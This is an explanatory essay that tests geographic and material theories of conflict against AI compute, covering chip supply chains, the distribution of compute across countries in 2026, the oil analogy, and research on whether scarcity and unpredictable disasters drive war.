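# Geographic and material explanations of conflict, applied to AI compute

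## What material theories of conflict claim, and why they are applied to AI compute

A material theory of conflict uses geography, resources and technology, rather than people's ideas or leaders, to explain why societies fight or cooperate. It starts with a society's endowment, meaning the amount, quality and location of its resources, such as farmland, an oil field or a mountain range that armies struggle to cross. Such theories go back at least to ancient Greece. Governments and analysts now apply them to compute, the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, often by calling compute the new oil.

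Writers on the subject tend to conflate three claims: that endowments shape a society's character, that they shape its incentives to attack, and that they decide who wins. Separating these claims helps before asking whether that comparison predicts anything.

### Character, incentives and victory

The French jurist Montesquieu made all three claims within a few pages of *Spirit of the Laws* (1748), in the book titled *Of Laws in the Relation They Bear to the Nature of the Soil*. On character, he wrote that barren ground makes people industrious, courageous and "fit for war", while fertile ground makes them soft. His evidence was that German districts with rich peasants, such as Saxony, supplied worse troops. On incentives, he observed that people leave poor land for better land and never the reverse, so most invasions have struck countries with natural advantages. In that argument, invaders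 come because the land is worth taking, whatever their temperament. On who wins, he wrote that people on the plains cannot hold out against a stronger power, while mountains favour the defenders because an invader must haul up all its ammunition and food at great expense.

These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true without the others. A country can own something that everyone wants but be too strong for anyone to try to take it. An endowment that would decide a war may even prevent one, if the weaker side expects to lose and gives way.

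It is easy to confuse competition for a resource with a reason to go to war over it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Uphold Digital Sovereignty, Avert Digital Autarky* begins with the wars that states fought a century ago over land, oil and precious metals, and then describes nations as "fighting" today for data, computer hardware and rare earths. The battle it describes is a dispute over a company, the British chip designer Arm. This dispute is evidence of competition, but not that chips give anyone a reason to send troops.

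The British geographer Halford Mackinder put forward the best-known modern claim about who wins in a 1904 lecture to the Royal Geographical Society. He argued that railways, and later the internal combustion engine, had ended the age in which sea powers dominated, according to the summary in Classics of Strategy's *On Halford J. Mackinder's The Geographical Pivot of History* (2008). The advantage was passing to whoever held the interior of Eurasia, which he called the "pivot". If such a power used the continent's resources to build fleets, *The Geographical Pivot of History* says, "the empire of the world would then be in sight". Mackinder did not think geography decided everything, and told his audience that "Man and not nature initiates, but nature in large measure controls." His argument also depended on railways changing what a state could do with the steppe, so a claim about geography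 like his can stop being true when technology changes.

### Environmental determinism and what replaced it

The claim about character has the longest history and the worst record. Its strong form, environmental determinism, holds that climate and land fix what a people is like and how far it can develop. The Greek physician Hippocrates thought that Asia's even climate left its inhabitants unwarlike and that Europe's changeable weather bred better fighters. Montesquieu argued that cold air tightens the body's fibres and adds to their force, while warm air slackens them. His physiology is wrong, but the doctrine did not depend on it. Geographers ranked peoples by climate, and colonial powers cited the ranking to justify conquest and the exploitation of labour in the tropics. Those who believed that parents pass on acquired traits could treat the supposed defects as hereditary. The American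 geographer Ellen Churchill Semple mapped civilisation and wildness onto the terrain of the Philippines. Time's *Sir Halford Mackinder, The Natural Seats of Power, 1904* (2013) points out that Mackinder, too, was an enthusiastic imperialist.

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) revived geographical explanation and turned it against the racism of earlier versions. Diamond argues that Europeans could colonise other continents because of Eurasia's environmental advantages, not because of any inborn superiority. Eurasia had cereals that were easy to grow and animals that people could domesticate. Because it runs from east to west, crops could spread a long way within a similar climate. Surplus food then supported craftsmen, metalworkers and record-keepers. Critics can check each step, for example by counting the species that people could domesticate or dating how fast crops spread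 along each continent.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that after 1500 geography affected which countries grew richer only through the institutions it had helped to form. Montesquieu made a similar point when he wrote that countries are cultivated in proportion to their liberty, not their fertility. The geographer Andrew Sluyter objects that the revived theories have not broken cleanly enough with their imperial predecessors, which is a fair warning about how people use such theories. Still, when a theory states its steps, critics can show which one fails, whereas almost any fact could be made to fit an eighteenth-century remark about the temper of a nation. Interest in material theories has also returned in the study of international relations, where Kearns (2010) describes theorists who want to take up Mackinder again because of his attention to material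 forces.

Montesquieu sometimes argued in the modern manner, by proposing a mechanism that depends on a stated condition. He noticed that the Arabs and the Tartars were both herding peoples, yet in his account the Arabs were free and the Tartars lived under despots. He explained in *Of Laws in the Relation They Bear to the Nature of the Soil* that the Tartars lived on a vast level plain with no forests, towns or other refuge, so a defeated clan had to accept whatever the victor imposed. Anyone can test this explanation by comparing other herding peoples who had a place to retreat to with those who did not.

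### How compute is made

Applying a theory of this kind to compute requires knowing roughly where compute comes from. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the process. A design firm such as Nvidia decides what the chip should do, works out the logic of the circuit and uses specialised software to turn it into a physical blueprint. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. The blueprint then goes to a fabrication plant, or fab. TSMC of Taiwan is the most important operator of advanced fabs.

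Chip fabrication begins with writing the blueprint onto photomasks, which serve as stencils. The fab coats a disc of very pure silicon, 30 centimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the mask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and the fab etches away the material beneath them. It repeats this layer after layer, through hundreds of steps, and a speck of contamination at any step can ruin a chip. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that produce it.

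A different facility usually cuts the disc into chips, tests them and packages them. Packaging an AI chip means mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, fast memory chips that keep the processor supplied with data. Manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, and operators install thousands of them in data centres, which need a large and steady supply of electricity.

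The compute used to train a model depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast each one is and how long they run. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that larger numbers of chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33 per cent and better chips for about 27 per cent. Compute is therefore work that durable machines do over time. It cannot be stored, so the hours when chips sit idle or a data centre has no power are lost.

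The producer of a chip, the owner who controls it and the country that hosts it can all be different. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, has TSMC fabricate them, and rents out their use without selling them. Oil production was similarly divided when foreign companies pumped oil under concessions from the host government, but the oil came out of the host's ground. With compute, the host may contribute little more than a site and electricity.

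### The oil analogy

The official version of the analogy came with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). Its slogan is that the 20th century ran on oil and steel and "the 21st century runs on compute". Gabai attributes the line to Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, and reads it as a statement about what world power now rests on. The declaration that the governments signed, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is more sober. It lists semiconductors, minerals, energy and data centres as fields for cooperation and contains no reference to oil.

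*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues more fully that compute resembles other strategic resources in four ways. Compute is valuable to economies and militaries, a few countries and firms hold most of it, governments can control who gets it, and it is scarce. As evidence of value, the essay reports that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. As evidence of scarcity, it notes that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times more than five years earlier, after inflation. The precedent for control is the 1941 US oil embargo against Japan, which by then relied on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil (Ding and Dafoe, 2020, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*). US export controls on AI chips are the present-day counterpart.

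IAPS also responds to the objection that more efficient methods make compute matter less. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for roughly a tenth of the training cost, and John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that American export controls had pushed Chinese firms towards efficiency. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips and companies would sell off the chips they have, but the opposite is happening. This refutes the idea that scarcity is an advantage, but it is a weaker answer to the more modest claim that efficient methods reduce the harm an embargo does.

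The four similarities between compute and oil support the claim that compute affects who wins, and they show that one state can withhold it from another, but none is a reason to expect an attack. Perhaps that is why people who share the analogy draw on different parts of oil's history and reach such different policy conclusions. IAPS uses it to show that export controls can work. In *Digital oil*, a policy paper in *International Affairs*, Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer oil to the more common comparison with nuclear technology and recommend international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips. Campanella and Haigh (2025), who expect chips and data to be "the oil of the future", look for ways to make the United States less vulnerable. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that data centres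 in the Gulf will tie the United States to the region's security, as oil did.

Compute differs from oil mainly in that it is manufactured. A reader commenting on the IAPS essay at Wildeford's newsletter wrote that compute is "not discovered, but made", so it will never be found under strategically awkward territory. Gretzinger's *The Compute Bloc* likewise contrasts oil, whose distribution depended on geology, with compute, whose distribution depends on a supply chain. Supply can therefore grow wherever someone is able to build, and owners have some choice about where to put it. Scarcity may also be temporary. Someone in the same discussion recalled that much of the optical fibre laid in the late 1990s sat unused once new technology let each strand carry more. CSIS adds that compute has no single place that a state could capture. It depends on several chokepoints, which are stages of supply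 held by so few parties that they can cut others off.

How much this weakens the analogy depends on how it is used. IAPS compares compute with steel-making capacity as well as with oil, and steelworks are also built. People can also learn to manufacture a resource they once had to find. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and the British blockade cut Germany off. But German chemists had learned to make synthetic nitrogen, and Ding and Dafoe note that without it Germany might have lost the war much earlier. When a good is already manufactured, a rival that is cut off can try to make its own from the start, though it still has to learn how.

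Oil and chips also differ in how quickly an embargo takes effect, a less obvious difference that may matter as much. An army burns its oil and needs more next month, so an embargo hurts it as soon as its stocks run down. Chips already in a data centre keep working after an embargo begins, so the rival first loses growth and replacements, and loses existing capacity only slowly.

### A test by conditions

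Listing likenesses and differences cannot settle which parts of oil's history carry over. Ding and Dafoe offer a better model, although they built it for another question, namely when a good deserves the attention of a government at the highest level. Their answer is a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. For example, a firm that buys from a single foreign supplier does not bear the whole cost to its country if that supplier stops selling. Rivalry, which the paper calls "nationalization", is the extent to which the externality falls on one nation rather than equally on its competitors. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero on any one makes the product zero. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most states can easily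 make or buy them, so they score zero on externality. Damage to the ozone layer is important and affects people other than those who cause it, but it harms rival nations equally, so it scores zero on rivalry. Oil and chips score on all three factors.

States will not necessarily fight over oil or chips just because both are strategic in this sense. The form of the reasoning still carries over, in that a conclusion holds only if every condition it needs holds. Each material mechanism can therefore be tested in the same way, by stating the conditions it needs, checking whether it worked in past cases where they were present, and then asking whether compute meets them.

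Capture is an attack meant to possess a resource. The attacker must want the resource, be able to seize it with acceptable losses, and be able to use it afterwards. A chip factory that would stop working in the attacker's hands is not worth capturing, however valuable it was before. Denial is an attack or restriction that keeps a resource from a rival. It requires less, because the attacker only has to reach the resource or its supply. Around the First World War, the British set fire to oil fields and the Germans torpedoed freighters for this purpose. A theory of denial can therefore apply to compute even if a theory of capture does not.

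The test also has to be applied to each stage separately, since "compute" covers a design office, a lithography machine, a fab and a power line. In 1986 the United States used too broad a label when it declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe show that Japan dominated only certain kinds of tool, such as grinders for ceramics. New suppliers of some other kinds were emerging in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, and the agreement held them back, which left American buyers with fewer alternatives to Japan.

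## Who holds AI chips, chip factories and electricity in 2026

No country has every stage of the AI compute supply chain. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, but nearly all of them are made in Taiwan, and the lithography machines used to make them come from the Netherlands. Countries rank very differently depending on which stage is measured, so anyone using a theory that treats a country's compute as a single quantity has to choose a stage.

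### Chips by host country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate, using customs records to follow shipments from Taiwan, where manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips, to the countries that import them. It estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The American lead is growing, with the United States taking 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

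China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, 何 reports, but a smaller share of computing power because its chips are weaker on average. Smuggling also makes its total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2023.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China a larger share of computing power, 15 per cent, but it measured the supercomputers in its own dataset, so the lower figure of 10 per cent is not evidence that China's share has fallen.

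All other countries share less than a fifth. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) find that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. They know of no major concentration of working AI chips in South Korea, although South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

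### Owners and users

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI reached these figures by tracking who acquired chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It converted the chips into H100-equivalents using each one's highest specified speed, so real performance may differ.

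According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. The gap between this figure and the 10 per cent that China hosts does not show that foreigners own half the chips there, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and relies on company disclosures, while the hosting figure relies on customs data and covers a later date. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China.

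Two of the most important AI developers in the world, OpenAI and Anthropic, would barely appear in a ranking of chip owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

### Factories, lithography and memory

Chip production is far more concentrated than hosting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC. AI chips bring in only about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, 2026). TSMC also makes processors for phones and many other products, so stopping its factories would do damage well beyond AI. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only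 ASML builds.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Memory made up 63 per cent of component costs in late 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Digital Today. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

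### Electricity

Spare electricity is harder to count than chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but a surplus on a grid is useful only if a data centre can connect to it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled data centre finances and found that getting power quickly matters more than its price. They estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value, and that doubling its electricity price would cost less.

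The United States and the United Arab Emirates top the ranking of places to build, largely because big projects move fastest there. Germany comes last because its projects take longest. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If war delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the Emirates would drop to fourth.

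This fits poorly with a purely material theory. Gulf states do have energy, and they advertise it to developers along with their capital. But a country's usable electricity also depends on how quickly officials grant permits and grid companies connect new customers, and those are facts about institutions. In China the tighter limit appears to be chips. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's large data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

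Power will matter more as sites grow. If the trends measured in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

### Hosting compute without controlling it

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) started from the assumption that the location of chips matters a great deal, because every state can enforce its laws on its own territory. In October 2023 they took a census of cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that customers choose between when they rent computing power. They covered three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). For each region they recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2023, or either of two versions Nvidia had made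 for China. They also interviewed ten experts.

Of the 187 cloud regions identified in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. China had 27 of these, the United States had 22 and the rest of the world had 52. The newest chips, H100s, were available in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

The researchers then sorted countries by what a government could do with the chips on its territory. The "Compute North" consists of the United States, China and 15 other countries, which host chips powerful enough for developing AI. Their governments could, for example, demand an audit before a developer starts training a model. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" host only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. Their governments can therefore decide which systems run locally but have little influence over how developers make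 them. The remaining countries form the "Compute Desert", which hosts no AI chips from these providers.

The census counts cloud regions rather than chips, a weakness the study acknowledges. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with many thousands, which helps explain how China could rank ahead of the United States. The study also leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. The distribution of AI chips has also changed quickly. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none of which offered AI chips, yet it is now near the top of the ranking by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

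The study also leaves out the provider's nationality. A cloud company must obey the laws of its home country as well as those of the host country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can use warrants to demand data that an American company holds anywhere in the world.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, measured how often this second claim arises. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the sources by hand, and found 775 running or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. For each project they looked for the operator, the company that runs the site or provides its cloud services. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

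| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies, including those inside China | 8% | 5% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | under 1% |
| Domestic companies, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because they run the larger ones. Among projects that mention AI, their share of investment rises to 56 per cent. The paper puts the total for all foreign operators at 53 per cent, but this counts Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the total is about 49 per cent.

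Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They take an outside estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76 per cent figure is very rough because it combines a share of capacity with a share of investment, and a third of the investment has no known operator. The researchers also asked their search tool specifically about "sovereign" projects, which may have biased the sample towards projects that governments like to announce. Still, only a very large error would overturn the main finding that building a data centre at home often means inviting a foreign company to run it.

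A country that replaced the foreign operator would still depend on whoever supplies the chips. In every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify the processors, an American company had designed them. Hawkins and colleagues, whose later work is cited in *Beyond Training* (2026), accordingly distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty: the country where the chips are located, the provider's home country, and the chip vendor's home country.

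Along the whole supply chain, what a country's companies supply can differ from what its territory hosts. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and record which countries take part in each. Swiss companies supply nine of these elements, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts four, including a stage of chip packaging and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither hosting an element nor having companies that supply it gives a government control by itself.

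Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim does not amount to control either. An American court order to a data centre in Malaysia works only if the company complies and the Malaysian government does not block the order. Unlike a distant government, the host can also tax a data centre, inspect it, cut its electricity or send in the police. Most of these powers can stop the machines from working, but making the machines work for the host is harder because it takes the operator's staff, software and suppliers. A host is therefore much better placed for denial than for capture.

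### A country that hosts 10 per cent, owns 2 per cent and makes none

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute. One country hosts 10 of them, its companies own 2 somewhere in the world, and it produces no chips. Foreigners then own at least 8 of the 10 units in the country, or all 10 if its companies keep their chips abroad.

How large is its endowment? That depends on whom the country is quarrelling with:

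- **A neighbour with no role in the chip industry.** The foreign owners have no reason to leave, so the country can rent as much of the 10 units as it can pay for.
- **The owners' home government.** That government can order its companies to stop serving local customers. The country is left with the 2 units that its own companies hold, if those are at home. It could seize the other 8, but would then have to run them without the owners' help.
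- **The countries that make the chips.** All 10 units keep running at first, but the country cannot replace or add to them.

The last case would be mild for a few months, but its effect would grow as the world's stock of chips grew. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a country that starts with 10 units out of 100, loses none and adds none will have 10 out of 250 after one year and 10 out of 625 after two. Its share will fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent and then to 1.6 per cent.

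Iran faced a similar problem when it nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and lost its British engineers and most of its customers. But the oil stayed in the ground, so Iran could sell it later. An idle data centre cannot store its unused computing time to sell later, and its chips age in the meantime.

A single number for this country's compute would therefore mislead in most disputes. For a theory about who wins, the useful figure is the compute a country could still use against its particular opponent. For a theory about who attacks, it is the compute an invader could use after taking the site, which may be far less than 10 units.

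### Physical properties of compute, oil and farmland

Several of the differences between compute and older resources come from physical facts, which matter for whether anyone can seize, hold or destroy it.

| Property of compute | Oil | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| People manufacture it | Geology fixes where it is, though exploration finds more | Mostly fixed, though clearing and irrigation add some |
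| It loses value within years | Keeps indefinitely in the ground | Lasts for generations if farmers look after it |
| It needs continual supplies and software | Wells need crews, parts and pipelines | Needs labour, seed and water, mostly from nearby |
| Others can cut it off from afar | Outsiders can block sales, but not the holder's own use | Very difficult |
| Much of it stands in large, visible sites | True of refineries and export terminals | Visible, but spread over a wide area |

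**Manufacture.** The supply of AI chips can grow faster than the output of any oil field. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But not every company can do this. Huawei still makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, despite strong government backing and a huge home market.

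**Loss of value.** The experts that Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought Nvidia's 2017 chip might already be too slow for training by 2023, though adequate for running finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* shows that newer chips have since largely displaced the H100 from Nvidia's sales. But old chips keep some value, and providers still offered the 2017 chip in 81 of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips six years after its launch. Someone who seized a data centre would get several years of declining use from it, which is much less than a conquered province offers.

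**Supplies and software.** Data centres need constant power and cooling. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that these needs and network delays prevent operators from moving compute freely. AI chips also depend on their makers' software, such as Nvidia's CUDA. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that American chipmakers get over 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China, which also holds about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

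**Remote cut-off** is harder against someone who physically holds the chips and has electricity. A cloud provider can close a customer's account from another continent, and a government that controls chip exports can withhold the next generation of chips. Cloud providers can also control where a model runs. *Beyond Training* describes settings they already sell that confine a customer's work to chosen countries. Russia and Iran, both under Western sanctions, hosted no AI chips from the six providers in the 2023 census.

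As of July 2026, a little over 60 giant AI data centres were running or under construction, three of them in China. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that they total about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the AI compute in use worldwide. Some of these sites are unfinished, so the share they already run is smaller. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* notes that satellite images can usually reveal data centres with tens of thousands of chips. An attacker could therefore locate a good part of the world's AI compute, but most of it is in smaller sites or in large ones that researchers have not yet identified.

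## Scarcity and uncertainty, and whether they make societies violent or cooperative

A few countries hold most of the world's AI chips. If hardship makes societies violent, the others would probably turn aggressive. Anthropologists and economists have tested whether hardship has this effect by studying peoples who lived with droughts, famines and cattle thieves. Some found that people exposed to such dangers share more and trust one another more. The results depend partly on which kind of scarcity the researchers measured.

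Chronic scarcity is predictably having too little most of the time. Many farming villages go hungry every year in the months before the harvest. A sudden shortage is an unexpected loss, as when locusts eat the crop. People can also fear a future shortage while they have enough. Villagers with full granaries may still remember the last drought and know that another could come in any year.

The argument that hardship leads to predation, meaning taking resources by force or threat, needs several premises:

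1. A society lacks something it needs, or expects to lack it.
2. It has no cheaper remedy, such as producing more, drawing on stores, trading or asking for help.
3. Someone within reach has the resource and is weak enough to rob.
4. The attackers could use what they took, and soon enough for it to help.
5. Those who decide on the attack expect to gain from it, even if others do the fighting.

In a cultural version of the argument, a society that raids for long enough comes to admire fighting and keeps fighting after the hardship ends. Most researchers measure some form of hardship and some form of violence and check whether the two are correlated. They seldom observe the steps in between, so a strong correlation can still leave most of the argument untested.

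### Unpredictable disasters and war

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from the anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember. In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), they concluded that people may go to war mostly because they fear nature and, partly as a result, fear others. They described the method and the numbers again in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004).

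The Embers used a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. Two coders read ethnographers' accounts of each one and independently rated how often it fought, on a five-point scale. Coders also rated chronic scarcity and the threat of natural disasters, defined as a history of unpredictable floods, droughts or pests that destroyed food. The Embers left out societies that an outside power, usually a colonial one, had forced to stop fighting, because war there was artificially rare.

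The threat of disasters was the strongest predictor of war, with a standardised coefficient of 0.59. This means a society one standard deviation higher on that measure scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on the frequency of war. Teaching children to mistrust others came second, at 0.30. Together the two accounted for half of the variation in how often societies fought, and two-thirds among societies without a state. Chronic scarcity did not significantly predict war once the analysis included other factors.

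Two further findings led the Embers to think that fear mattered more than hunger. Societies that remembered disasters but had suffered none in the 25 years the coders examined fought about as often as societies that had suffered them in that period. Victors nearly always took land or other resources, even when they had no shortages at the time. The Embers reasoned that people were building a reserve against a disaster they could not foresee. A hungry season that comes every year is easier to prepare for and usually kills fewer people.

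This is good evidence that unpredictability and war went together, but the fear is an inference, because the coders rated histories of disaster, not what people felt. More than 70 per cent of the societies that no outsider had pacified fought at least once a year, so the study mostly explains why some warlike societies fought more than others. It is weaker evidence about what would make a peaceful society start fighting.

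The relationship was weaker in states. The Embers suggest this is because states can move surplus food to a stricken area and also have other resources to worry about. They add that industrial societies might go to war over a threatened oil supply, though their sample contained hardly any industrial societies to test this on.

### Climate shocks and conflict

*Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) illustrates a basic weakness of comparisons between societies with the example of Norway and Nigeria. The two countries differ in climate and in how much civil conflict they have, but they also differ in countless other ways, and nobody can measure and account for all of them. By this standard, the Embers' result would not count as evidence of a cause.

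Hsiang and colleagues therefore used only studies that compare a population with itself at different times. They collected 60, or reanalysed the data so that they fitted this general model:

conflict(i, t) = β × climate(i, t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + error(i, t)

Here i is a place and t is a period. The term μ accounts for permanent differences between places, such as terrain, and θ accounts for whatever affects all places in the same period, such as a global recession. With these accounted for, β is the change in conflict when a place's climate departs from what is usual there.

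For each standard deviation towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall, the median estimate was a 4 per cent rise in violence between individuals and a 14 per cent rise in conflict between groups. These increases are relative, so a region with a 5 per cent chance of group conflict in an ordinary year would have a 5.7 per cent chance in a year one standard deviation warmer.

In *One effect to rule them all?* (2014), Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 colleagues, many of them specialists in armed conflict, disputed the result. They argued that the studies overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. Of the 22 on modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, so treating them as independent made the average look more precise than it was. They also argued that the studies were too different to average, since the outcomes ranged from non-violent land seizures to civil war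 and the causes from heat waves to worldwide El Niño cycles. Finally, they objected that the selection favoured striking results. A single paper from 2004 represented the link between a country's rainfall and civil war, although several later papers had reached other conclusions.

Buhaug and colleagues then repeated the analysis for civil conflict alone. They included all the main climate measures from each study and always compared conflict with the climate of the previous period. The median effect fell to 3.5 per cent, and the uncertainty range included large effects in both directions. On that estimate, the region's chance of conflict would rise from 5 per cent to about 5.2 per cent, or possibly not rise. After a further reply from Hsiang's team, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, conceded a minor coding error but stood by their criticism.

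The critics' caution seems right for civil war, where the studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. But the critics did not reanalyse violence between individuals, and they say that climate may still influence armed conflict.

Even a firmly established effect of climate on conflict would not show that scarcity was the cause. Heat can ruin a harvest, but it may also make people irritable. Hsiang and colleagues exclude results that hold income constant, because heat may cause conflict by making people poorer, and controlling for income would hide that effect. This is sound for measuring the total effect of climate, but their average cannot separate the effect of scarcity from that of irritability. The modern conflicts in dispute were also civil and communal, so neither estimate predicts what one state will do to another.

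### Herding, revenge and inherited habits

Evidence for the cultural version comes mainly from herding peoples. A thief can steal a herd in one night, but not a field of wheat. Social psychologists have proposed that herders protect themselves by gaining a reputation for violent revenge, and that this grows into a "culture of honour" in which retaliation is a duty.

Cao, Enke and colleagues (2022), in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, tested the idea worldwide. They measured how much each of 1,127 historical ethnic groups had depended on herding and linked the groups to people who speak related languages today. They counted armed conflicts between 1989 and 2016 in the territories of more than 6,000 language groups and compared groups within the same country. Groups with one standard deviation more ancestral herding had about 10 per cent of a standard deviation more conflict, or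 roughly 0.13 more events. Controlling for population, land area, rugged terrain and other factors lowered the figure to about 7 per cent.

In a survey of almost 74,000 people in 75 countries, those from regions that historically herded more were also somewhat more willing to punish unfair treatment and take revenge. Herders' folktales contained more violence and punishment. *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, a revision of the paper, also reports that descendants of herders are more often involved in conflicts motivated by retaliation.

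Violent peoples probably did not simply choose to herd, because the suitability of the land largely determined who did. However, the effects are small, and correlations of this kind can look stronger than they are because neighbouring peoples resemble each other for many reasons. The proposed cause is also how easily others can take the animals, rather than scarcity in the ordinary sense, and a rich herder has more to lose than a poor one.

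In *Saharasia* (1998), the geographer James DeMeo argued that the lands from the Sahara through Arabia to Central Asia began to dry out around 4000 BCE, and that famine there damaged how parents treated children. In his account, the resulting violent, male-dominated cultures then spread to the rest of the world through migration and conquest. As evidence, DeMeo mapped the customs of more than a thousand societies and found the harshest customs concentrated in that region.

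The map does not support a claim this strong. Ethnographers recorded most of those societies thousands of years after the supposed cause. Neighbouring peoples also share ancestors and borrow customs, so a hundred similar societies in one region may count as only a few independent cases. Organised killing also began before the drying and occurred outside the belt. At Talheim in Germany, archaeologists found a mass grave of more than 30 people killed in an attack around 5000 BCE.

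People's behaviour during a famine may not reflect their permanent character, as a famous mistake about the Ik of northern Uganda shows. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them in the 1960s, saw relatives snatch food from each other, and concluded that chronic scarcity had made their culture selfish. Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk (2021), writing in Anthropology News, point out that Turnbull had arrived during a severe drought and famine. When Townsend lived with the Ik in 2016, they routinely shared food. In experiments where they could give money to an anonymous stranger, they were about as generous as people elsewhere.

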